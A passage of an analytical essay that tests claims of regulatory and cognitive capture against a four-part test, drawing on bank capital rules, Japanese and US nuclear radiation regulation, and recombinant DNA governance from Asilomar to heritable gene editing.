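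Canada had chosen different rules, limiting banks' total borrowing relative to their capital, whatever their risk models indicated, and requiring insurance on mortgages with small deposits. The FSA thought these rules might have made an important difference. Only about 2.5% of Canadian mortgages were subprime (made to riskier borrowers), compared with around 20% of new American mortgages at the 2006 peak. Canada sat on the Basel Committee with the United States and Britain, so the other members could have studied a working alternative.

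### Which parts of the test are met

The belief that markets regulate themselves can be traced only partly to the banks, since academic economists, politicians and think tanks also promoted it. The narrower idea that a bank's own model should determine how much capital it must hold can be traced more clearly to the banks, because they were already using such models when regulators accepted them in 1996.

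The view could certainly have passed from banks to regulators through job moves, consultations and supervisors stationed inside banks, but there is less evidence that it did. Beim's footnote and Turner's recollections are suggestive, but nobody has produced anything like the dated emails that Li found in the trade office.

The evidence for *untested alternatives* is the strongest of the four. Critics had explained the faults of value at risk in writing, and Canada was using a simpler limit. But the OCC and the Basel Committee invited comments and revised their drafts. Anyone claiming that alternatives went untested therefore has to show that officials failed to examine the main objections, and the public record is often not enough to establish whether they did.

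Whether decisions were *tilted against the mandate* depends on the agency. The Federal Reserve's decision on mortgage lenders is the clearest case, because the 1994 law covered the loans these lenders made. The other cases are less clear, since the OCC could cite the Supreme Court's support and the FSA could cite its duty to consider London's competitiveness. Basel II was meant to make banks safer, but the losses of 2008 do not prove that it failed, because most of the crisis developed before it applied.

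None of these decisions clearly passes all four parts. Regulators' trust in banks' internal models comes closest, but it mainly lacks evidence that regulators got this trust from the banks rather than from academic finance. If they got it from academics, this would be a case of capture by an expert community, with the banks as the main beneficiaries.

### Bank models since the crisis

Regulators still use banks' models but have since come to rely on them less. In 2017 the Basel Committee stopped banks from using their own models for losses from fraud and system failures, and restricted their use for some large loans. It also set a floor, so that if the standard weights would require a bank to hold $100 million of capital, the bank can use its models to reduce this to no less than $72.5 million. For trading, the committee replaced value at risk with a measure of the average loss beyond the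 threshold, which addresses one of the faults that Daníelsson and colleagues described.

The European Union began to apply most of these changes in January 2025. Its floor started at 50%, rose to 55% in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030. The EU postponed the new trading rules until at least 2027, and Britain chose to start in 2027. American regulators proposed in 2023 to stop large banks from using internal models for credit risk, but they had not adopted the proposal by the end of 2025.

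## Nuclear power regulation in Japan and the United States

Critics mostly accuse bank supervisors of leniency, while nuclear regulators face accusations of both leniency and excessive strictness. Some critics say Japanese officials came to share the utilities' belief that a severe accident would not happen. Others say American officials adopted an excessive fear of small radiation doses from the specialists who advise on radiation protection.

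### The Atomic Energy Commission's two tasks

Congress created the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run the country's nuclear programme. In 1954, Congress allowed private companies to own reactors and told the AEC both to encourage the new industry and to ensure its safety through licensing.

The two tasks came into conflict over emergency cooling. Reactor fuel stays hot after a shutdown, so if a pipe breaks, emergency water has to reach the core quickly. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the water never reached the model core. The AEC issued interim standards and opened hearings in 1972, where researchers from its own laboratories testified that they doubted them. The AEC adopted stricter standards at the end of 1973. In the mid-1960s, it had also updated its estimate of the worst possible accident. It found worse consequences than it had published in 1957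 and withheld the result until 1973.

This was poor regulation, but it is not a good example of cognitive capture. The AEC had largely created the industry and had to persuade reluctant utilities to join it, and much of the optimism therefore began inside the agency. The law also required officials to promote nuclear power, so those who favoured its growth were carrying out part of their mandate.

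The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC. In January 1975, a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, and a separate agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research and promotion. The AEC's regulatory staff moved to the NRC and presumably brought their outlook with them, but their new agency was not responsible for promoting nuclear power.

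### What Japanese regulators knew before Fukushima

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), founded in 2001, belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. Officials rotated between the agency and the ministry, and NISA made no surprise inspections. The Washington Times (2011) reported that after the accident at Fukushima, a NISA spokesman admitted having assumed that safety could be left to "the same group that both promotes and regulates the industry".

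The network around NISA included the utilities, their federation, and academics who sat on advisory committees and often received research money from the industry. Its members told the public, and especially the towns that hosted reactors, that a severe accident would not happen. The Japanese call this claim the "safety myth". It made safety improvements awkward, because a utility that added a safeguard would seem to admit that its plant had been unsafe.

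On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid. A tsunami about 14 metres high then flooded most of its emergency generators, and three reactor cores melted. The Diet, Japan's parliament, set up the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC), which reported in July 2012. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, the commission held 900 hours of hearings and made nine trips to nuclear plants. The commission's ten members included a seismologist, a chemist, two doctors and two lawyers.

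NAIIC found that by 2006 the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), knew that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its power. NISA knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this danger, but gave it no specific instructions. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant. The main buildings stood 10 metres above the sea, and the design allowed for a tsunami of less than 6 metres. TEPCO did not give NISA the 15.7-metre figure until four days before the accident.

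The design figure came from a method that the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published in 2002. Utility employees held many of the seats on the committee that wrote it, and the utilities paid for the research.

The regulators' record on the loss of power is worse. A 1990 Japanese guideline exempted designers from considering a long blackout, on the grounds that engineers would soon restore the power lines or the generators. The United States had required plants to prepare for blackouts since 1988. In the early 1990s, Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, which advised the government, reviewed the subject. It told the utilities that they did not need to plan for a long blackout, then asked them to write the justification. NISA ignored several requests for the records of this exchange, so NAIIC had to use its legal powers to get them.

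NAIIC concluded that the relationship between NISA and TEPCO amounted to "regulatory capture". According to GEPR (2012), a Japanese energy-policy website, one section of the full report is titled "Regulatory Agency Made Captive of TEPCO and FEPCO" (FEPCO is the utilities' federation).

### Money and belief in the Japanese case

NAIIC documented many material ties between regulators and the nuclear industry. The ministry above NISA wanted nuclear power to grow, utilities gave jobs to retired officials, and the utilities' federation lobbied against new rules. TEPCO feared that stricter rules would interrupt its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. NAIIC also described a shared belief that the plants were safe. Regulators had publicly committed themselves to this belief, which made them reluctant to write new rules or learn from foreign ones.

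It is hard to tell how far officials sincerely held this belief. Those who requested a justification may have been so confident about blackouts that they considered it a formality, or they may have known their position was weak and wanted help defending it. The companies did not rely on the regulator sharing their view. Brookings' *Preventing Nuclear Meltdown* reports that four nuclear companies admitted in 2002 to concealing evidence of cracks from NISA, and that seven of 12 utilities admitted in 2007 to having falsified safety records. A company has little reason to hide a crack from officials who will excuse it, so the companies must have thought that NISA might act.

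National culture is another explanation. In his preface to the English version of the report, NAIIC's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the disaster "Made in Japan" and blamed habits such as reflexive obedience. GEPR objects that regulatory capture is plainly not unique to Japan. This is a good objection, since obedience cannot explain why the regulators, who had the legal authority, deferred to the companies.

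### The linear no-threshold model

The opposite charge, against the NRC, concerns very small doses of radiation. A person typically receives 0.3 to 0.4 rem (the unit of dose used in the United States) a year from natural sources such as radon gas and cosmic rays. The NRC limits workers to 5 rem a year and members of the public to 0.1 rem a year from the activities it licenses.

According to the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, every dose adds to the risk of cancer in proportion to its size, however small it is. If *D* is the dose in rem, then

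added risk of fatal cancer = β × *D*,

where β is commonly put at about 0.0005. One rem would therefore add 0.05 percentage points to a person's lifetime risk. On a threshold model the added risk is zero below some dose, and on a third model, called hormesis, small doses are good for people.

The effects of small doses are very hard to measure, because about 20% of Americans die of solid cancers anyway. If 10,000 people each receive one rem, the LNT model predicts five extra deaths on top of about 2,000, a number that typically varies by about 40 through chance alone. Suppose that researchers compare *n* people who received a dose with *n* who did not. For the expected difference to be twice as large as the typical chance variation, they need

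*n* ≈ 5.1 million / *D*².

At 10 rem, each group needs about 51,000 people. At 1 rem, each needs 5.1 million, and at the public limit of 0.1 rem, each needs more than 500 million, which exceeds the population of the United States. Differences in smoking and diet make the task even harder.

The best evidence for the model comes from survivors of the atomic bombs, among whom cancer deaths rise in proportion to dose down to about 10 rem. Below that, chance variation and small biases increasingly obscure any effect. Studies of large groups of radiation workers so far support a linear relationship for some cancers even at low doses, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA*. The society, a professional body, has itself criticised how the NRC's rules work in practice, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger.

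Critics of the model base their case partly on biology. Cells repair damaged DNA and respond to low doses in ways that a straight line does not reflect. Specialists who use the model often allow for this by assuming a lower risk per rem at low doses, but they disagree about how much lower. Sceptics also point out that nobody has demonstrated harm at the legal limits. Steven Biegalski, a nuclear engineer at Georgia Tech, says in E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026) that there is "really no evidence" of a negative health effect at those doses. The lack of evidence is a weaker argument than it sounds, because the calculation above suggests that a real effect at the public limit would be practically undetectable.

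Science alone does not settle what a regulator should do while the effects of very low radiation doses remain uncertain. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) last substantially revised its radiation protection standards, in 1991, it said that these effects were not firmly established. It chose the linear no-threshold (LNT) model as a matter of policy because it had no convincing evidence of a threshold below which radiation is harmless.

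The NRC also requires its licensees to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA), so a plant that meets the dose limits must still reduce doses further where this is reasonable. The LNT model does not require anyone to reduce doses without end, though people often treat ALARA as a consequence of it. If risk is proportional to dose, preventing one rem is worth the same whether the worker would otherwise have received four rem or one. A regulator can therefore set a dollar value for each person-rem prevented and not require reductions that cost more. The NRC uses $5,200 per person-rem, which at a β of 0.0005 comes to about $10.4 million for each death prevented.

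### The charge of excessive caution

In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). Trump accused the NRC of trying to protect Americans from the most remote risks without proper regard for the drawbacks of doing so. He wrote that the LNT model and ALARA "lack sound scientific basis" and lead to absurd results, such as protecting people from less radiation than they receive from nature. Other energy sources also cause harm, for example through air pollution, so blocking a reactor may lead to more deaths.

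Trump did not describe this as capture. He partly blamed the NRC's hourly fees, because the agency earns more when a review is slow. He also cited the small number of reactors the NRC has authorised since 1978, but this is weak evidence of obstruction because no American utility ordered a new reactor for nearly three decades after that year.

One can still make a serious case for cognitive capture from this history. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of specialists, recommended in 1959 that radiation doses be kept "as low as practicable". The NRC's 1991 standards adopted the ICRP's 1977 recommendations, with some exceptions. The ICRP resembles what Haas calls an epistemic community, with common methods, a common theory of harm and a policy to promote. The toxicologist Edward Calabrese has argued for years that geneticists in the 1950s overstated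 the evidence for the linear model, though other specialists reject his account. If regulators took a cautious assumption from these specialists and gradually came to treat it as fact, they may have stopped considering the drawbacks of that caution.

The NRC comes close to admitting this in a rule it proposed in July 2026. It writes that ALARA's test of reasonableness has gradually become an expectation that licensees will use any available means to reduce doses, and that companies generally spend far more to avoid a dose than the NRC's own figure would justify.

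### The regulator's defence

The NRC has often rejected the specialists' advice when it was stricter than the NRC's own rules. Around 1990 the ICRP cut its recommended limit for workers from 5 rem a year to an average of 2, but the NRC kept its limit at 5. In 2012 the NRC's staff asked to begin work on a lower limit, and the commissioners refused. They let the staff work on updating the methods for calculating doses, but the NRC abandoned that project in 2016 after many commenters doubted that it was worth the cost. The NRC has also kept its limit of 15 rem a year for the lens of the eye, although American and international specialists now recommend less. The specialists' outlook seems to have influenced the staff more than the commissioners who made the decisions.

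The NRC has also considered less cautious policies. According to the campaign group NIRS, which opposes the executive order, the agency adopted policies in 1986 and 1990 that treated some doses as too small to regulate, and Congress overturned them. In 2015 the NRC received three petitions to abandon the LNT model, double the limit for workers to 10 rem, raise the limit for the public to match, and end the lower limits for children and pregnant women. The petitioners relied heavily on hormesis. The NRC reviewed the research and rejected the petitions in 2021 for lack of compelling evidence.

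In its review, the NRC gave weight to the fact that no authoritative scientific body supported hormesis. But these bodies share much of their training and data with the ICRP, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. The petitions were also easy for the NRC to refuse because their demands were extreme. The more moderate complaint, that ALARA has no clear stopping point, got less attention until 2026.

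The NRC can also be lax. Brookings reports that the NRC's inspector general found 24 instances of plants failing to report equipment defects, and attributes such failures to weak enforcement. The NRC could still be too cautious about small radiation doses, but it is hard to call it simply overcautious.

### What happened to the radiation standards

The executive order required the NRC to reconsider the LNT model and ALARA, and to consider fixed limits instead. The NRC had nine months to propose new rules and 18 months, until late November 2026, to finish them. After several delays, it published its proposal on radiation on 15 July.

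The NRC kept the LNT model. It wrote that the model "continues to be the most appropriate" basis for protecting people and that no alternative was ready for use in regulation. It considered a system of fixed limits alone, but found no scientific consensus on a dose below which radiation does not cause cancer. It cited a 2020 analysis suggesting that any such threshold would be no higher than 1 rem, well below the yearly limit for workers.

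The NRC proposed to remove ALARA from its rules. According to *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026), the general limits would stay the same, with specific duties at lower doses. Above 0.1 rem a year, a company would have to train its workers in radiation protection, and above 0.5 rem it would have to monitor each worker's dose. Below 5 rem, companies could decline further protection by showing that it cost too much, with $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable threshold. The NRC could also allow higher limits for the public in individual cases.

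In a presentation to the NRC, the Committee to Bridge the Gap (2025) warned that the order could allow public doses 100 to 1,000 times higher than those permitted today. The July proposal contains no such general increase, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* criticises it for weakening protection while confirming the science behind that protection. The NRC can consistently do both, because accepting the model does not require unlimited spending on small doses. Its timing is harder to defend. In 2021 it answered complaints about ALARA's cost by saying that the principle required only reasonable measures. It now says that this is still true of the principle but that practice has departed from it.

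*US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (Murphy, 2026) reports a dispute over the NRC's political independence. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, said that Trump's orders had compromised it, partly because the NRC must now submit changes in regulation to the White House for approval. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, denied any loss of independence and told E&E News that the White House was not pressuring the agency to take specific action. An order from an elected president can explain why an agency changes a policy without changing its view of the science, which distinguishes it from cognitive capture.

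According to Pillsbury's *NRC Radiation Framework Revisions*, the Department of Energy had already dropped ALARA from its own rules in January 2026 without adopting a direct replacement. As of early December 2026, the NRC had not issued its final radiation rule. In November it announced a narrower role for its independent committee of reactor safety experts, which will focus on new designs and other safety-significant issues. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman supporting the change. The narrower role may save time, but it could also give the NRC fewer chances to hear from experts outside its staff.

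### Both charges under the four-part test

| Part of the test | Japan: the utilities' belief in safety | United States: the specialists' caution |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable frame | Partly met: the utilities promoted the belief, but so did the ministry | Met: the NRC based its 1991 standards largely on ICRP advice |
| Route into the agency | Met: committees, lobbying and the rotation of officials | Met: the NRC formally adopted published recommendations |
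| Untested alternatives | Met: regulators dismissed long blackouts and left the tsunami risk unresolved | Mostly not met: the NRC examined other models, but neglected the cost of ALARA |
| Decisions tilted against the mandate | Met: NISA did not make TEPCO act on a known danger | Not shown |

The case that Japan's nuclear regulators were captured is strong, but money and political pressure might explain their decisions even if they did not share the industry's beliefs. NAIIC's finding of regulatory capture is therefore better supported than a finding of cognitive capture would be.

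The charge that the NRC was captured is weakest on its mandate, because from 1975 its main duty was safety and another agency was responsible for promotion. In 2024 Congress required the NRC to regulate efficiently and without unnecessarily limiting the use of nuclear power. Trump's order goes further and makes "facilitating nuclear power" part of the NRC's mission, which brings back some of the AEC's dual role of promoting and regulating nuclear power. Decisions that fitted the NRC's mandate in 1991 might therefore conflict with it today.

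The harm is also uncertain. The NRC estimates that its proposed radiation rule would save the industry about $9.5 million a year, which is tiny for an industry with roughly 100 gigawatts of capacity. If the estimate is anywhere near correct, ALARA cannot have done much to hold back nuclear power. But the estimate leaves out benefits that the NRC could not quantify, such as reactors that companies might build if the requirements were clearer, so it does not settle how much harm ALARA has done.

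Critics who accept one of these charges should take the other seriously, but they need not accept both. Anyone who calls NISA captured because its officials shared the utilities' outlook and met them constantly has to call the NRC captured too, because its staff had the same relationship with radiation specialists. The specialists had no commercial interest, but the NRC's officials still had to judge for themselves. Someone who thinks that the ICRP captured the NRC through its published advice can hardly dismiss the Japanese case, where regulators asked the utilities to write the justification for a decision the regulators had already made. But a critic who relies on the blackout records has much better evidence against the Japanese regulators than anyone has yet produced against the NRC.

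The specialists and the industry are not fully separate either. NAIIC found that the Japanese utilities' federation, while lobbying for looser radiation rules, had paid for Japanese ICRP members to travel to the commission's meetings. If this money had any effect, it would have made the specialists less cautious.

The evidence differs partly because people have searched harder in Japan, where Fukushima led to a parliamentary inquiry that could compel officials to hand over documents. The harm from excessive caution, which comes from unbuilt reactors and the pollution from whatever replaces them, is less visible and has never led to a comparable search of the NRC's files. An investigator could start by checking inspection records for plants that the NRC penalised for refusing measures that cost more than $5,200 per person-rem.

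## Biotechnology from Asilomar to gene editing

The molecular biologists who advised the US government on genetic engineering in the 1970s were proposing rules for experiments that they and their colleagues wanted to do, whereas the radiation specialists who advised the NRC did not run the power stations. Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA cut from different organisms. They can put it into a bacterium, which copies it while multiplying and may start to make a new protein, such as human insulin.

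Recombinant DNA appeared when people were already arguing about cloning and the redesign of human beings. According to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, the public often saw the technique as the start of that future, though the researchers had quite different aims. They mostly worried that a dangerous microbe might escape from a laboratory.

### From a moratorium to laboratory rules

Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, gives a detailed history of how scientists responded to the hazards of recombinant DNA. He is not a neutral witness, because he issued the eventual rules as director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist telephoned to object, and Berg postponed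 the experiment. In 1973, scientists at a conference heard how easily they could now join DNA from different sources, and they asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The Academy put Berg in charge of the study.

Berg chose six colleagues, who met with him for one day in April 1974. In July the group asked scientists worldwide to voluntarily put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The group also asked NIH, which paid for much of the research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting of "involved scientists".

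The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants, of whom 83 came from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the press. The organisers had invited people who were doing or considering recombinant DNA research, or who knew something useful about its hazards, and Berg drew up the final list. A few lawyers also came.

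The participants agreed to match the containment of each experiment to its estimated risk. They described four levels, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms with airlocks and compulsory showers. For the riskier work, scientists would also use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Experiments too dangerous for any containment then available would have to wait. Nobody needed to know the risks precisely at the start, because later evidence could move an experiment up or down the scale. The scheme also shifted the question from whether scientists should do this research to what kind of laboratory they needed.

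The experts did not all agree. Andrew Lewis, a virologist who worked with hybrid viruses, was the only member of his panel to insist that experiments with animal viruses wait for safer methods. James Watson, who had helped launch the moratorium, now wanted to end it without strict rules. On the third evening the lawyers warned the scientists about lawsuits, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might come to control their research. Fredrickson writes that the warnings made the scientists more determined to "close ranks". The next morning they approved the organisers' statement, with four or five hands raised against it. Stanley Cohen, one of the inventors of the technique, protested that he could not support a text without seeing its wording.

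One day later, NIH's new advisory committee met for the first time and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. NIH issued its full guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4. The committee consisted mainly of biomedical researchers, according to *Asilomar Goes Underground* by the historian Robin Wolfe Scheffler (2025). NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* describes "extensive scientific and public airing" of the issues beforehand, including at public meetings of two advisory committees. The guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money.

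### Questions the conference left out

Three months after the conference, Baltimore (1975), one of its organisers, wrote to ask the US arms control agency whether the treaty against biological weapons covered recombinant DNA. He explained that the conference had not discussed weapons because participants were more concerned about the effects of current research on public health. The omission looks worse in hindsight because, as Cobb (2025) writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret weapons programme, and members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved.

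Participants at the conference did not discuss commercial use either, although they included researchers from several large companies. Stanford and the University of California had applied in 1974 for a patent on the method that Cohen and Herbert Boyer invented. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* notes that both men signed the call for a moratorium. Berg learned of the patent application a few weeks before the meeting and was horrified. Cobb thinks that if the application had become public, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich.

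The record on ethics is more mixed. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha (2015) write in *CRISPR Democracy*, the best-known case against the Asilomar conference, that the organisers explicitly excluded ethics. But the organisers' report lists "ethical and legal concerns" among the programme's five subjects, although the scientists heard mostly about regulation and legal liability. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist who attended, complained in the year of the conference that nobody had explicitly considered the wider social and ethical consequences, including the eventual engineering of human beings (reported in Inf'OGM, 2025).

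Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter asking for public participation and a longer moratorium. The conference did not formally discuss the letter. Senator Edward Kennedy later said that the scientists "were making public policy" and "making it in private."

No meeting of three and a half days could have covered all this, and a narrow agenda was probably necessary to reach any agreement. Participants also acknowledged that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might later cause serious problems. But at least one organiser had a further motive. *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025), published by GMWatch, a group that campaigns against genetically modified food, quotes Baltimore in 1974 describing the coming meeting as a way of "avoiding governmental responses" that he expected to be too restrictive. He also admitted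 that scientists were caught between their own interest and the public's. The first remark is evidence of the intent that Carpenter and Moss require for a charge of capture, though someone who wants to avoid clumsy laws may also want to prevent an epidemic.

### The citizens' board in Cambridge

In 1976 Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in densely populated Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of its own biologists objected, and a newspaper article brought the dispute to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting the university. After two crowded hearings, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 research, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It also voted to set up a review board.

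The city manager, James Sullivan, explained his choice of board members in a letter (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a mixture of supporters and opponents because each side would spend its time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of biologists, because they were the people in dispute and most already had settled opinions. He therefore appointed residents, including a former mayor, a structural engineer, a nun who worked at a hospital, a public health nurse and an infectious disease doctor. The board still had some prior views among its members. Scheffler notes that one of them, the scholar Sheldon Krimsky, was aligned with Science for the People.

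The members met twice a week for four months and heard both sides. Cambridge Day reports that none of them had done biological research. In January 1977 they recommended that P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with extra precautions, such as monitoring the health of researchers. The council adopted their proposals in February and banned P4 research. Cambridge also required the universities to include laboratory technicians on their biohazard committees and researchers to take safety training. The National Library of Medicine describes these requirements as going beyond NIH's rules. The biologists George Wald and Matthew Meselson disagreed about the research, but the Harvard Crimson found that the board impressed them both. Baltimore complained to his university's provost that the new ordinance prohibited work that NIH allowed.

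The board's conclusion is good evidence that the scientists at Asilomar had not just talked themselves into a convenient answer. People with no stake in the research heard its critics at length and still agreed that most of it could proceed. But the board was answering much the same question as the scientists had. Sullivan had asked it whether P3 research might harm public health, and told it to review NIH's methods of containment. The board wrote that the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering were "beyond the scope of our charge."

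Residents did improve the answer to that narrower question. When the biotechnology company Biogen wanted to open a laboratory in the city in 1980, the board met again and found that many nearby buildings had wooden sewer pipes more than a century old, which were notorious for leaking into basements. A national committee of biologists would probably not have known about the pipes. Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste before it reached the sewer.

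Scheffler finds that companies came to value such rules because a town whose ordinance had survived a public fight was more predictable than a town that had never had such a fight. By 2024, ninety communities around Boston had rules on recombinant DNA, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology research in the world. The rules clearly did not prevent this growth, though they may not have caused it, since Harvard and MIT were a large part of the attraction.

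### Genetically modified crops in the United States and Europe

Containment doesn't work for crops, which farmers grow outdoors. According to Jasanoff and colleagues, the scientists at Asilomar did not consider deliberate release because they felt unable to assess its risks reliably.

In 1986 the Reagan administration decided to regulate biotechnology under existing laws and divide the work among existing agencies. Officials would judge a product by its characteristics, not by the process that produced it. The argument for this is that a poisonous tomato is equally poisonous whether it came from genetic engineering or ordinary breeding, and ordinary breeding can also have unexpected results. Jasanoff and colleagues see the decision as an extension of Asilomar, because it treated the technique itself as needing no control beyond the laboratory. That is plausible, but the administration favoured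 deregulation in general and might have made the same choice without the biologists.

In 1993 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, recommended that regulators judge genetically engineered foods by "substantial equivalence". Assessors compare a new food with its conventional counterpart, and if the two match in the ways that matter, they treat the new one as equally safe. If an engineered potato has the usual amounts of starch, vitamins and natural toxins but contains one new protein, assessors concentrate on whether that protein is toxic or likely to cause allergies. This approach is practical because toxicologists cannot feed animals a hundred times the normal amount of a whole food, as they would with a chemical.

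However, the method can reveal only differences that somebody measures, and the OECD did not define how much similarity was enough. In 1999 Erik Millstone and two colleagues argued in *Nature* that regulators were using the comparison as an excuse not to require biological tests. International guidelines in 2003 described the comparison as a starting point for a safety assessment, not an assessment in itself. It also does not address several of the issues people were arguing about, such as who would own the seeds.

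From 1990, European law instead regulated genetically modified organisms because of how they were made, and required approval before anyone released one. In *Designs on Nature* (2005), Jasanoff compares the United States with Britain and Germany. American officials asked whether particular products were dangerous. British officials treated genetic modification as a new process that deserved caution even without evidence of harm. Germans argued about the whole programme of biotechnology, including the state's part in promoting it, partly because of what biologists had done under the Nazis. Jasanoff attributes these differences to what she calls civic epistemology, or how a country's public expects people to test and defend claims to knowledge. Americans tend to trust open contests between opposing experts, while the British tend to trust experienced individuals with a record of public service,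 and Germans committees that represent all the relevant groups.

All three countries had access to the same biology, so the biology cannot have determined the American frame, but that does not make the frame wrong. In 2016 the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that foods from engineered crops were less safe than others. They also found that herbicide-resistant weeds had become a major agricultural problem where farmers relied too heavily on crops engineered to tolerate herbicides. Europe has since moved some way toward the American position. Its highest court ruled in 2018 that the rules for modified organisms covered gene-edited ones, but in December 2025 negotiators provisionally agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from most of those rules.

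### Asilomar again in 2025

In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. They came from six continents and included social scientists, artists, Indigenous people, and campaigners both for and against genetic engineering. Sixty were younger "next-generation leaders", according to Cernea Clark's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (2025). The programme covered weapons, the release of engineered organisms and public involvement, which the first conference had neglected.

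GMWatch was among 49 organisations that, together with 41 individuals, signed a statement rejecting the meeting as "a closed-door event of screened participants". The statement said that several scientists critical of biotechnology had applied to attend but were not admitted. One of the younger participants wrote, in an account GMWatch also published, that most of those present effectively worked in biotechnology.

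Cobb, who took part, lists other gaps. Participants did not debate genetically engineering humans, or gene drives, which spread a modification through a wild population. They barely discussed experiments that make viruses more dangerous, though the organisers had raised the subject. Inviting more people therefore did not guarantee that they would discuss the most contentious questions.

The participants also had much less power than those of 1975. They produced 27 "entreaties", each of which needed only about 30 supporters, and no agency was waiting to adopt them. Participation at Asilomar has clearly widened, but the smaller and more uniform group of 1975 wrote rules that took effect within a day.

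Recent disputes better indicate whether the frame has changed. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but organisms mainly use one form of each. A "mirror" bacterium would use the opposite forms, and immune systems might not recognise it. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, even with built-in containment, unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe. One of them was Kate Adamala, a biologist who had worked toward making mirror cells. Michigan Public (2025) lists her among those at the anniversary meeting. Scientists were again the first to define the danger, but this time they asked whether the work should happen at all, and recommended against their own research.

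Scientists again took the lead on heritable gene editing, which changes the DNA of future generations. Baltimore and Berg were among those who called for a moratorium in 2015, and the American academies planned an international summit. Jasanoff and colleagues objected that scientists would once more decide which questions were worth discussing. The summit did not stop the Chinese researcher He Jiankui, who announced in 2018 that twins had been born from embryos he had edited. Discussion has since spread beyond such summits. In November 2026 Wits University described a national dialogue in South Africa on what circumstances, "if any", would justify allowing heritable editing, and whether it could become socially acceptable.

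### Whether the scientists narrowed the question or judged it well

Those who think the scientists narrowed the question can point to the later disputes over modified crops, the fiercest of which concerned matters that Asilomar had left out, such as patents, ecology and the power of large companies. Scientists often assumed that opponents misunderstood the risks, when many were worried about something else. Because the first rules covered only containment, anyone with another concern had to raise it later, after companies had invested. The case of the sewers also suggests that the biologists missed facts that mattered even to the narrow question they did consider.

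Defenders of the Asilomar scientists can reply that they stopped promising research without proof of harm, which few professions have done. They set strict rules and loosened them as evidence came in. By 1977 experts had largely dismissed the fear that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could become a dangerous germ, and NIH substantially relaxed its rules from the end of 1978. None of the feared hazards had appeared when Fredrickson wrote, some 15 years after the conference. A wider agenda in 1975 might have produced something like the 27 entreaties, with no safety rules.

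The good safety record is strong evidence against a common hazard but weaker evidence against a rare one. If *n* independent experiments have caused no accident, one can be about 95% confident that the risk in each is below 3/*n*. After 100,000 experiments, that limit would be 3 in 100,000, which is small but not negligible if the accident is an epidemic. Containment may also have prevented accidents, though this explains less of the record after the rules were relaxed. If the danger really was tiny, Watson was closer to the truth about its size than the scientists who called for the moratorium. But the organisers were right to set up a procedure that allowed early mistakes to be corrected, at least about the hazards it covered.

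NIH's 1976 guidelines clearly meet the first two parts of the four-part test. The containment frame came from the biologists and reached NIH through a committee they had requested. The guidelines meet the third part only partly, because NIH held public meetings and heard critics but published its draft environmental impact statement after issuing the guidelines. Nobody has shown that the guidelines went against NIH's mandate to support health research, and they probably delayed some research more than necessary. On this evidence, the guidelines were not a case of cognitive capture.

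An agency can still be captured by a frame that is right about the facts it covers, if the law also requires the agency to examine facts the frame leaves out. Patents and the future of farming were mostly not NIH's responsibility, so NIH was not failing in its duty when it left them out. But federal law did require agencies to consider the environmental effects of their major decisions.

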